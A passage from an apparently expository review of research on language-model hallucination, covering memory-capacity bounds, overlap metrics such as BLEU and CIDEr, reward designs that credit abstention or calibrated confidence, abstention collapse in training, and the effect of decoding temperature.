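At an error rate of 17 per cent, this is 2.5 bits per fact, while the small filter uses four. Each extra bit per fact can halve the error rate. With 8 bits per fact, the best possible rate is 1 in 256. If there are a million facts and a trillion plausible falsehoods, a memory with that rate still accepts 3.9 billion falsehoods. Storing the million facts without errors would take about 21.4 bits each.

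### The best scores for facts and falsehoods

Guo and Li extend this bound to a model that scores each claim from 0 to 1 by its confidence that the claim is a fact. They assume that the facts are a random selection from a vast number of plausible claims, so the model has no pattern to learn. They also assume a closed world, in which every claim outside the stored set counts as false. This removes the unseen truths that the singleton bound in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* depends on, so limited memory is the only remaining obstacle.

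Write $\mu_K$ for the distribution of scores that the model gives to facts and $\mu_N$ for the distribution it gives to non-facts. As facts become a vanishing share of all claims, the theorem says,

$$\text{minimum bits per fact} = \min D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mu_K \,\|\, \mu_N)$$

where the minimum covers all pairs of distributions that keep the errors within chosen limits. If facts and non-facts received the same scores, the divergence would be zero. Such a model needs no memory, but its scores are useless.

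The best distributions depend on how one measures error. Under log-loss, the usual measure in training, a score of *x* gives a loss of −ln *x* for a fact and −ln(1 − *x*) for a non-fact. Guo and Li prove that there is then exactly one best solution, in which every fact and a fraction *q*\* of non-facts get the same score, *x*\*, and the other non-facts get zero. This requires log₂(1/*q*\*) bits of memory per fact.

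Giving doubtful claims intermediate scores is no safer. If only non-facts received a certain score, that score would identify them as false, and the model could lower it to zero without using more memory. The remaining non-facts get the same score as facts because the model has not stored enough information to tell them apart.

With 3 bits per fact, for example, *q*\* is 1/8. If errors on facts and non-facts count equally, the best shared score is 1/(1 + 1/8), or about 0.89. The model is then 89 per cent confident in every fact and one in eight non-facts. These scores are calibrated on a test with equal numbers of facts and non-facts, since eight out of nine claims with that score are true.

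The theorem guarantees that some falsehoods share the facts' score, but whether that score is high depends on how errors are weighted. If an error on a fact counted a millionth as much as an error on a non-fact, to reflect how rare facts are among all possible claims, the shared score would be close to zero. High confidence in falsehoods is optimal only when recognising facts matters enough. That is a reasonable assumption for a chatbot, because people expect it to know things.

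A model that may reject some facts has more options. With 8 bits per fact and simple yes-or-no decisions, the trade-off is:

| Facts the model rejects | Lowest possible share of falsehoods it accepts |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 256 |
| 10 per cent | 1 in 680 |
| 50 per cent | 1 in 262,144 |

Abstention can therefore reduce hallucination a great deal, but the model also loses facts that it could have given correctly.

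### High scores and the low-probability definition

Suppose a user asks the model with 3 bits per fact whether Bridge A opened in 1931, and the model may answer only "yes" or "no". The score is the probability of the token "yes". If the claim is one of the falsehoods that share the facts' score, that probability is 0.89, the same as for the true year. The hallucinated "yes" is then much more likely than "no", and any threshold that removes it also removes every true "yes".

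This contradicts the idea that low probability defines hallucination. Low scores are still informative, since a score of zero in the example always indicates a falsehood. But the model already rejects those claims, and the falsehoods it outputs are the ones with high scores.

For free text, the result is weaker. The "Is it valid?" classifier applies a cut-off to probability, so it is also a membership test and faces the same trade-off between hallucinating and rejecting facts. But the false claims it accepts need not have exactly the same probability as true ones. The theorem also does not cover claims a model can work out from a pattern or check against a supplied document. Guo and Li note that retrieval helps because it gives the model an external memory.

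### Experiments with random strings and book numbers

To test the theorem, Guo and Li trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. The models had between 8,767 and 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the stored strings and an equal number of new random strings labelled as false.

The models gave many false strings scores near zero, but gave others the same high scores as the stored strings. The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12 per cent above the theoretical minimum for the errors the models made. Giving facts more weight in training made the models recognise them better but also accept many more false strings. With little weight on facts, the scores spread out and fitted the predicted shape less well.

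Guo and Li then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, to learn either 10,000 random 13-digit numbers or 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. They did this by training a small set of added weights. The false ISBNs had realistic prefixes and valid check digits. All twelve runs came within 14 to 22 per cent of the minimum. Pretraining made learning faster but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off. One ISBN run stored about 3.44 bits per book. Even an ideal memory of that size would have to accept one in eleven false ISBNs to recognise all the real ones.

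The experiments show that networks can come close to the theoretical limit when they train directly on this task with very little memory. They are weaker evidence about chatbots, which write answers instead of scoring claims and learn mostly from text without labelled falsehoods.

Large models may not be short of memory, either. The small transformers stored about 2 bits per parameter, and at that rate a model with 2 billion parameters could hold 4 billion bits. Guo and Li reply that only a small part of this capacity is available for random facts. Grammar and other regularities reduce the training loss more, so models learn them first, and common training techniques discourage memorisation. The fine-tuned models stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per added parameter.

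Guo and Li also cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues with 400,000 invented profiles. A model with about 253 million parameters was 40 per cent accurate on people who appeared four times in training. At 2 bits per parameter, it could store about 1,265 bits per profile, probably far more than it needed. The model may have used little of its memory for these people, as Guo and Li argue, but four appearances may also have been too few to learn from.

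A cleaner test would train models that differ only in size on facts that each appear many times. The singleton rate would be zero, so the singleton bound would not require any errors. Guo and Li's theory predicts that small models would still accept falsehoods, and that the minimum rate of these errors would halve with each extra bit available per fact. The theory could also help explain invented references, which the singleton bound does not cover well.

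### Compression failure and the decision to abstain

Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, examine too little information in the prompt rather than too little memory in the model. They consider yes-or-no judgements about supplied evidence, such as whether a set of passages supports a claim. The order of the passages should not matter, but it often changes a model's answer, so their method averages over several random orders.

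Let $\bar q$ be the average probability that the model gives to an outcome, and *p* the probability that a trusted reference gives it. Chlon and colleagues define the information budget, $\bar\Delta$, as the average KL divergence of the model's distributions from the reference, and prove that

$$\bar\Delta \ge p \ln\frac{p}{\bar q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-\bar q}$$

The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. The inequality follows from standard results and holds for any model. Chlon and colleagues interpret the right-hand side as the information needed to justify an answer. They call a shortfall of this information a compression failure, which appears as a hallucination.

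Their abstention rule divides the measured budget by the amount needed for a target reliability. To be cautious, they calculate that amount from the lowest probability found under any order. The model answers if the ratio is at least 1. Raising a probability of 0.10 to 0.95 takes 1.994 nats, so a budget of 2.0 is just enough. Starting from 0.02 takes 3.519 nats, so the same budget gives a ratio of 0.57 and the model abstains.

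Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 held-out questions with a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The model abstained on 24.1 per cent of them. The hallucination rate among its answers was between 0 and 0.7 per cent, but only 80.5 per cent of the answers were correct. The hallucination rate can be lower than the error rate because Chlon and colleagues count hallucinations using a separate yes-or-no criterion.

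More seriously, the test used the correct answers to calculate the budget. When the reference is certain, the budget is the average surprisal of the correct answer, which is high when the model is wrong. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.10 under every order. The budget is then 2.30 nats, more than the 1.994 required, so under the rule the model should answer, even though it gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.90. The rule seems to respond mostly to disagreement between orders, which increases the information required.

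In another experiment, Chlon and colleagues kept the number of passages at four and raised the number of supporting ones from zero to three. Accuracy rose by 45.6 percentage points and hallucination fell by 17.6, so better evidence clearly helped. But the measured budget fell by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, which again makes it hard to interpret the budget as the information available for an answer. The first version of the paper reported a rise of the same size, and the later version reversed the sign.

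Chlon and colleagues limit the method to cases with a trusted way to check answers, such as a database or software tests. But the method adds little if a database already supplies the answer.

This account's most distinctive prediction is that the order of the evidence matters. Shuffling the passages in a prompt changes neither the training data nor the model's memory, so neither the singleton bound nor Guo and Li's theorem predicts any effect. On 3,059 questions with 3 to 60 passages, the variation between orders grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. The slope was 0.147 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.0047 for the larger Llama-3.3-70B. Order is therefore unlikely to explain much of the hallucination in large models.

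### Competing components

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each trying to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, their information contributions would sum to zero, every component with relevant knowledge would have a reason to take part, and the result would be the best answer their knowledge allows. Karpowicz proves that these four conditions cannot all hold when the components compete over a fact they share.

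The proof assumes that the components hold statistically independent information and that each one's payoff is the value of the answer minus a payment. A theorem from economics then determines which payments make truthful reporting worthwhile, and those payments do not sum to zero. Karpowicz concedes that independence is usually too strong an assumption for neural networks, whose parts share much of their information.

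A second proof drops the assumption that the components are independent and averages their probabilities. If one component gives the next token a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which has a surprisal of 1 bit. The surprisals of the two components average 1.74 bits. Karpowicz treats the difference of 0.74 bits as confidence that the components did not supply. But the difference is the same whether the token makes the sentence true or false, and the combined model is less confident in the token than the first component is.

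A third proof shows a similar gap in a simplified transformer that adds up its components' scores. Dividing the network into components differently changes the size of this gap but not the output. Karpowicz therefore says that the theorems do not prove any output false, and leaves experiments to later work. To connect the gap to hallucination, one could fix the division in advance and test whether, among answers with the same final probability, those with more internal disagreement are false more often.

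## Training and grading by overlap with a reference answer

Even with enough data and memory, a model can learn to make unsupported statements if its training rewards them. Many training signals reward output that resembles a reference, such as a journalist's summary. This can lead to unsupported statements if the reference contains facts that are missing from the source, or if a wrong name barely lowers the score.

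### How overlap metrics score a wrong name

BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many of the output's phrases of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises short outputs. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how many of the reference's words or phrases occur in the output. CIDEr, from image captioning, compares phrase counts in the output and the reference, and gives more weight to rare phrases.

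Suppose the reference summary of the article about the Hexham fire is "A fire has destroyed a warehouse in Hexham".

| Summary | BLEU | ROUGE (single words) |
|---|---|---|
| "A fire has destroyed a warehouse in London" (false) | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| "Flames gutted a storage building in Hexham" (true) | 0 | 0.38 |

The false summary differs from the reference in one word out of eight. The true summary shares only three words with the reference and no three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero without smoothing. CIDEr would give more weight to "Hexham", but the false summary still shares far more phrases with the reference.

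*Counterfactual Data Augmentation improves Factuality of Abstractive Summarization* (2022) describes a training method that made news summaries more factual. In about 9 per cent of the samples, the new summary was factually correct but had a lower ROUGE score than the original model's. The paper attributes this to the reference summaries, which were written by journalists and often leave out specific details. A summary that copies those details from the article therefore matches the reference less well.

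### References with extra facts

According to Ji and colleagues, data causes hallucination mainly when references diverge from their sources. This divergence often arises when researchers build a large dataset by pairing existing texts automatically. WikiBio, for example, pairs the table of facts from a Wikipedia biography with the article's opening sentence. About 62 per cent of these sentences contain information not in the table.

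A model that learns to imitate such sentences also learns to add information that is missing from the table. Suppose many tables list a person's occupation as "writer" but omit nationality, and 30 per cent of the matching sentences say "French". If nothing else in the table is related to nationality, the model minimises its loss by giving "French" a probability of 0.3 for each of these writers, including the Norwegian ones.

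Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, proposed keeping the flawed data but telling the model how flawed each example is. This requires a hallucination score for every training pair, and the paper tests two. The word-overlap score is the share of words in the reference *y* that do not appear in the source *x*:

$$hal_{WO} = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|}$$

Here $W_x$ and $W_y$ are the sets of words in each text. If a table contains only the name Anna Weber and the occupation "writer", the reference "Anna Weber is a French writer" scores 0.5 because three of its six words are missing from the table, although two of those are just "is" and "a".

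The language-model score compares two networks with the same architecture. One predicts the reference from the table, while the other never sees the table and only learns how such sentences usually continue. A reference token counts as unsupported if the first network predicts a different token and the second network gives the correct one a higher probability:

$$hal_{LM} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} \mathbf{1}\{\tilde y_t \neq y_t \text{ and } p(y_t) > p(y_t \mid x)\}$$

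$\tilde y_t$ is the first network's prediction, and both probabilities also depend on the reference text so far. The second condition means the token has negative PMI with the table. After "Anna Weber is a", the network with the table predicts "writer", while the network without it gives some probability to many continuations, including nationalities, so "French" counts as unsupported.

The language-model score allows for inference. One reference describes Ozren Nedoklan as a Yugoslav footballer and manager, but the table has no occupation field and does not mention Yugoslavia, so the word-overlap score is high. The language-model score is zero because the table lists his clubs and his years as a manager.

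Filippova divided the scores into five bands and, during training, put a tag in front of each table to mark its band. At test time, the model always received the tag for the lowest band. Human raters then judged sentences for 200 tables. The comparison included a system by Liu and colleagues, which had the best published BLEU score, and one by Tian and colleagues, built to avoid hallucination.

| Model | BLEU | Faithful | Faithful or mostly faithful | Table cells covered |
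|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 45.4 | 41% | 55% | 4.7 |
| Filippova's network without tags | 41.0 | 51% | 67% | 4.5 |
| Tian and colleagues | 38.1 | 68% | 92% | 4.1 |
| Tags from word overlap | 36.5 | 76% | 82% | 4.3 |
| Tags from the language-model score | 36.1 | 66% | 80% | 4.5 |

The tags made the output much more faithful, and when they were based on the language-model score, the sentences covered as many table cells as before. Discarding the worst data worked less well. A model trained on only the cleanest fifth of the examples scored 31.9 BLEU and left out more information.

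The two systems with the highest BLEU scores were the least faithful. Filippova had no explanation for the gap in BLEU, but the extra facts in the references may account for part of it, since a model that guesses them sometimes matches the reference. The success of the tags also suggests that the network had learned from the references to add many of the unsupported phrases, since it added them without tags but could leave them out when the input was tagged for a faithful sentence.

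Others changed the reward instead. Cao and colleagues proposed penalizing every name, date or number that their classifier judged false in the training summaries. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (2023) replaced overlap with an automatic test of whether the article implies the summary, and reported summaries that were considerably more consistent with the article.

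### Reinforcement learning on CIDEr

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own outputs, and training raises the probability of those that get a high reward. Image-captioning researchers used CIDEr as the reward in a method called self-critical training. The method compares the CIDEr score of a caption sampled from the model with the score of the caption the model produces by greedy decoding. If the sampled caption scores higher, training raises its probability.

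To see how self-critical training affected hallucination, *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a metric called CHAIR. It checks captions for 80 kinds of object, using both object labels and human captions to determine what each image shows. One version is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the image, and the other is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas later repeated the comparison with their own models in *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021). The table gives results before and after self-critical training.

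| Model | CIDEr | Captions with a hallucinated object |
|---|---|---|
| *Rohrbach and colleagues* | | |
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% |
| TopDown with object regions | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% |
| *Biten and colleagues* | | |
| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1% → 11.9% |
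| AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1% → 9.6% |
| UpDown with object labels | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4% → 5.9% |
| AoA with object labels | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1% → 7.8% |

CIDEr scores rose in all nine cases, and hallucination rose in six of them, by between half a percentage point and more than five points. Rohrbach and colleagues suspect that CIDEr does not penalise invented objects enough. In one example, the photograph showed a woman on the phone and no bench. The caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 0.87, while "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 0.54.

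Part of the increase may come from decoding. Att2In hallucinated in 12.2 per cent of captions with a beam of five and 10.8 per cent with a beam of one. But Biten and colleagues did not use beam search, and their two standard models still got worse. Their UpDown model improved when it also received a list of the objects in the image, perhaps because the list reduced guessing.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a model trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score was lower than that of a model trained in the ordinary way (79.3 against 100.4), but so was its hallucination rate (8.2 against 10.7 per cent).

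These invented objects fit poorly with the idea that hallucinations are improbable. Models that hallucinated more tended to make errors that a text-only language model would also make, such as adding a fork after "A plate of food with broccoli and a". Reinforcement learning also makes a caption with a false object more probable if it scores well.

### Why BLEU helped in translation

An overlap reward does not always increase hallucination. Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, used minimum risk training, in which a model generates several candidate translations and learns to lower their expected error. They defined error as one minus a smoothed BLEU score. They trained a German-to-English model on medical texts and tested it on medical texts, computing manuals, laws, the Koran and film subtitles.

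They counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the German. On the unfamiliar texts, minimum risk training reduced the share of hallucinations from 35 to 29 per cent in one version of the system and from 33 to 26 per cent in another. BLEU rose slightly in both versions. The system translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it" before this training and as "We have found it" afterwards.

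Wang and Sennrich attribute the improvement to reduced exposure bias. In ordinary training, a model always predicts the next word after a correct beginning, so it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. Their original model gave the words of the correct translation higher probabilities than those of a random medical sentence, but only for the first few words. After that, the probabilities were similar, so a bad start could lead to an unrelated sentence. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later words.

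Self-critical training also trains models on their own outputs, so exposure bias alone cannot explain why captions got worse. The kind of error probably matters more. "Do not pass it" shares no words with "We found him", so BLEU gives it a score near zero, whereas a caption with one invented object can keep most of its matches. The German sentence largely determines what a translation should mention, but people describing a photograph choose different details, so a plausible extra object may well match one of the references.

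The experiment does not separate the effect of the BLEU reward from the effect of training on the model's own output. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) describes a way to reduce exposure bias without an overlap score, by replacing some words of the correct translation with random ones during training. Comparing the two methods on the same texts would help show how much the BLEU reward contributed.

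More recent evidence also supports BLEU when the references are good. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU scores with people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers. With five references written by strong language models, BLEU matched people's choices 74.2 per cent of the time, close to the 76.7 and 77.6 per cent for two reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences. With a single reference from a very weak model, BLEU matched people's choices 60.9 per cent of the time, less often than always choosing the longer answer did.

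Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward for training. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, averaged 44.6 on four tests of following instructions, compared with 45.9 when a reward model supplied the reward. They also report that training on BLEU made answers more factually grounded. In one of their examples, only the answer that correctly puts the world's population in 2000 at 6.1 billion matches the reference on that number. An overlap reward can therefore favour true answers if the references are accurate and the important facts make up enough of the text.

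### From overlap to right-or-wrong grading

The captioning and summarisation results above are now mostly of historical interest because they describe small models trained for one task, usually between 2017 and 2021. Developers of current chatbots start with pretraining, then train on examples of good answers, and then use reinforcement learning. The reward usually comes from a reward model or, when the answer can be checked, from a test of whether it is right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) says that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning uses such right-or-wrong rewards, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) still calls them a standard choice.

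Right-or-wrong grading is an all-or-nothing form of matching. It corrects the fault in the Hexham example by giving "London" no points, but it gives "I don't know" no points either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this makes hallucination persist after pretraining, separately from the statistical lower bound on errors. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, an answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p*, so abstaining never has a higher expected score than guessing, whatever the model believes.

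The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, including tests of science questions, mathematics and software repair. Nine of them mark answers strictly as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. The paper argues that adding a few dedicated hallucination tests would not help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

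Its proposed remedy is to subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, where *t* is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for 0.9. At 0.75 it is 3, although the September 2025 version of the paper prints 2.

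A test might have 50 questions like the one about the bridge, where the best guess is right 30 per cent of the time, and 50 like the one about the capital, where it is right 98 per cent of the time.

| Strategy | Right | Wrong | Score without penalty | Score with a 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 64 | 36 | 64 | 28 |
| Abstain on the bridge questions | 49 | 1 | 49 | 48 |

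Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties. The paper proposes stating the threshold in the instructions because otherwise no single way of answering is best, and people would disagree about how cautious a model should be.

The mathematics shows that guessing is the best strategy under this grading, but not how much of the hallucination in current chatbots the grading causes, since benchmark scores influence developers indirectly and training includes other rewards. Experiments that change the reward during training provide more direct evidence.

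### Giving abstention its own reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, rewarded a correct answer with 1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. If a group contains one abstention and one false answer, a right-or-wrong reward gives both the same score, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With three reward levels, the abstention becomes more likely.

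They trained on one set of factual questions and tested on four. The averages for Llama-3.1-8B are:

| Training | Wrong, no documents | Right, no documents | Wrong, with documents | Right, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 53.1% | 32.1% | 54.1% | 37.7% |
| Imitating correct answers | 75.2% | 24.8% | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.3% | 36.7% | 47.7% | 52.2% |
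| Three-level reward | 20.5% | 31.0% | 18.8% | 44.4% |

Without documents, the right-or-wrong reward produced more correct answers than prompting but also more false ones, because the model stopped abstaining. Training the model to imitate correct answers was worse still. This resembles the problem with WikiBio, except that the references contain facts the model doesn't know, rather than facts missing from a table. Wei and colleagues suggest that such training teaches a model to go beyond what it knows.

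The three-level reward cut errors by more than half but reduced accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points compared with the right-or-wrong reward. For a Qwen model of similar size, accuracy fell by about 10 points. On questions that almost no method could answer, the Llama model abstained 84.5 per cent of the time and gave false answers to the rest.

The size of the reward for abstaining controls this trade-off. On their main question set, raising it from 0 to 0.5 lowered the hallucination rate from 19.4 to 15.8 per cent and raised abstention from 24 to 33.7 per cent. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that moderate rewards for abstaining reduced errors without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

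Other designs reward abstaining differently. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the same full reward for admitting uncertainty as for answering correctly. A model that always abstained would therefore earn the highest possible reward, so the method depends on training changing the model as little as possible. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2 per cent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 per cent of a set of hard science questions, and its accuracy fell by less than 15 per cent in relative terms. For models that search the web, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) estimates how likely the model is to answer each question correctly. The reward for abstaining is one minus that estimate, adjusted if the model abstains too much or too little overall.

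A user-set threshold lets one model serve people with different tolerance for error. *TIAR* (2026) describes a scheme in which the user chooses a risk score *t* and the model earns 2*t* − 1 for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the probability of being right exceeds *t*.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

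Damani and colleagues have the model answer every question but also state its confidence, *q*, as a number from 0 to 1. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), subtracts the Brier score, a standard measure of how far a forecast was from the outcome:

$$R = \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - (q - \mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\})^2$$

If an answer is right with probability *p*, the expected reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, where it is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing its most probable answer and stating its confidence honestly. On the bridge question, a model that honestly states a confidence of 0.3 receives an average reward of 0.09, while one that claims certainty receives −0.4.

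Some measures of calibration don't work in this formula. With log-loss in place of the Brier score, an honest answer to the bridge question would score about −0.31, but the model could score zero by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They measured calibration error as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy.

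| | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Accuracy on the training task was less than one percentage point lower. In a separate mathematics experiment, calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and accuracy was 72.7 instead of 72.9 per cent. A variant that first imitated written analyses of uncertainty was better calibrated, but its accuracy on other tasks was 43.8 per cent, below the untrained model's 47.8 per cent.

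A model trained with RLCR still gives false answers, but it attaches a low confidence to many of them, and someone has to decide which answers to withhold. The calibration error of 0.21 on other tasks is large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

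### When abstention takes over

Penalizing errors during training can also teach models to abstain on everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that this often happens when the rewards are 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Abstentions earn the higher reward in these groups, so the model learns to abstain more. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

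Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) analysed this collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model answers with probability *a*, the effect of training on that choice is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when *a* is 0.5 but about 0.001 when *a* is 0.001. The same factor weakens the KL penalty that normally keeps a model close to its original behaviour. Hard questions can therefore push a model towards abstaining, after which neither the reward nor the penalty readily brings it back. The collapse also affects easy questions if the model uses the same internal signal to decide when to answer them.

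The experiment tracked a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 500 questions it could answer well. Within ten training steps, its median probability of choosing to answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When forced to answer, it was still right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse. A model with 7 billion parameters also collapsed within ten steps, but it recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

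GRPO can also change the penalty a developer intended. If a group contains one answer and many abstentions, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation removes the size of the penalty and leaves only its sign. A penalty of 4.5 points should make the model abstain unless it is at least 82 per cent sure, but in such groups training encourages it to answer whenever it is more than 50 per cent sure.

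TruthRL did not collapse, and Che and colleagues see no contradiction. Collapse requires that answering every question lose points on average, a condition they deliberately built into their own data. TruthRL's penalty was already 1 point, but its training questions may have been easy enough to avoid that loss.

They recommend making the model answer throughout training, rewarding both correctness and calibrated confidence, and applying the abstention threshold only when people use the model. This method resembles RLCR but gives more weight to correctness. Under RLCR's expected reward of *p*², a model gains very little from a small improvement on a question it almost always gets wrong.

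With the extra weight, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 43 to 69 per cent, and the share of questions on which its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 per cent. Che and colleagues read this confidence from the network's internal state, so they did not test whether the model could express it in words.

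## Whether choosing improbable tokens causes hallucination

Developers can change the decoder, the program that picks tokens from a trained model's probabilities, without changing the model. This allows a fairly direct test of the low-probability account. If improbable tokens cause false statements, a decoder that avoids such tokens should remove most false statements.

### Temperature and truncated sampling

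Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, temperature 2 takes their square roots, 0.949 and 0.316, which rescale to 0.75 and 0.25. Temperature 0.5 takes their squares, 0.81 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.99 and 0.01. Temperature 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. As τ approaches zero, the most likely token's probability approaches one, so "temperature 0" means greedy decoding.

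Truncated sampling removes unlikely tokens. Top-*k* sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities. Nucleus (top-*p*) sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, so the number of tokens it keeps varies with the context.

The two questions used earlier illustrate what each method does. The model gives the right capital a probability of 0.98 and splits its probability for the bridge's opening year into a well-calibrated 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

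| Decoding | Wrong capital | Wrong year for the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% | 74.5% |
| Plain sampling (temperature 1) | 2% | 74% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.04% | 73.1% |
| Top-*k*, *k* = 2 | 2% | 70% |
| Nucleus, threshold 0.9 | 0% | 74% |
| Greedy | 0% | 70% |

The choice of decoder matters a lot for the capital, which the model has learned, but hardly at all for the bridge, because no decoder can supply a year that the model never learned. Less random decoding should therefore prevent errors on familiar facts but do little for unfamiliar ones.

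### How much randomness matters in practice

The best-known evidence against random decoding comes from *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022), which had pretrained models continue short prompts and measured the share of named entities in each continuation that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. This error rate was 52.4 per cent for a model with 1.3 billion parameters using nucleus sampling at 0.9, compared with 39.9 per cent using greedy decoding. The gap was about as large for a model with 530 billion parameters (33.3 against 20.9 per cent). The measure is crude, since it counts a true name as an error if the article omits it, but it agreed fairly well with an expert's checks of 200 continuations.

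Greedy decoding had a serious drawback. A third of the smaller model's greedy continuations ended in a repeating loop, compared with 0.2 per cent under nucleus sampling. Lee and colleagues wanted the accuracy without the loops, and they guessed that randomness does most harm late in a sentence. Almost anything can follow a full stop, but after "Samuel Witwer's father is" few continuations are true. Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shrinks the threshold with each token of a sentence:

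$$p_t = \max\{\omega,\; p\,\lambda^{t-1}\}$$

With *p* = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and a floor ω of 0.3, the threshold is 0.9 for the first token, 0.81 for the second and 0.35 for the tenth. It reaches the floor at the twelfth token and returns to 0.9 when a new sentence starts. These settings gave the smaller model an error rate of 42.1 per cent, close to that of greedy decoding, with loops in only 7.1 per cent of continuations.

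Newer models also lose accuracy at high temperatures when tested only on facts they know. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) selected questions that each model had already answered correctly and asked them again ten times at rising temperatures. Accuracy fell for every model. Small Llama models lost more than 60 per cent of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. Accuracy could not have risen, because each model had already answered all of its questions correctly.

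On obscure facts, however, temperature made little difference. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperatures 0 and 1 on 1,094 questions about such facts, using four open models including Qwen3.6-35B and GPT-OSS-120B. The share of complete answers changed by less than half a percentage point in every model. For Qwen3.6 it was 15.8 per cent at temperature 0 and 16.0 per cent at temperature 1. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), where the models answered from a supplied context, most scores also changed little between these temperatures. The exception was Falcon-7B, an older small model, whose score on one dataset fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

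The largest measurement is in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), which tested 35 open models at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1. A program generated the documents from a database, so the right answers were known in advance. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared in no document, so any specific answer to them was a fabrication. Temperature 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 60 per cent of the 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware, and the least fabrication in 47 per cent.

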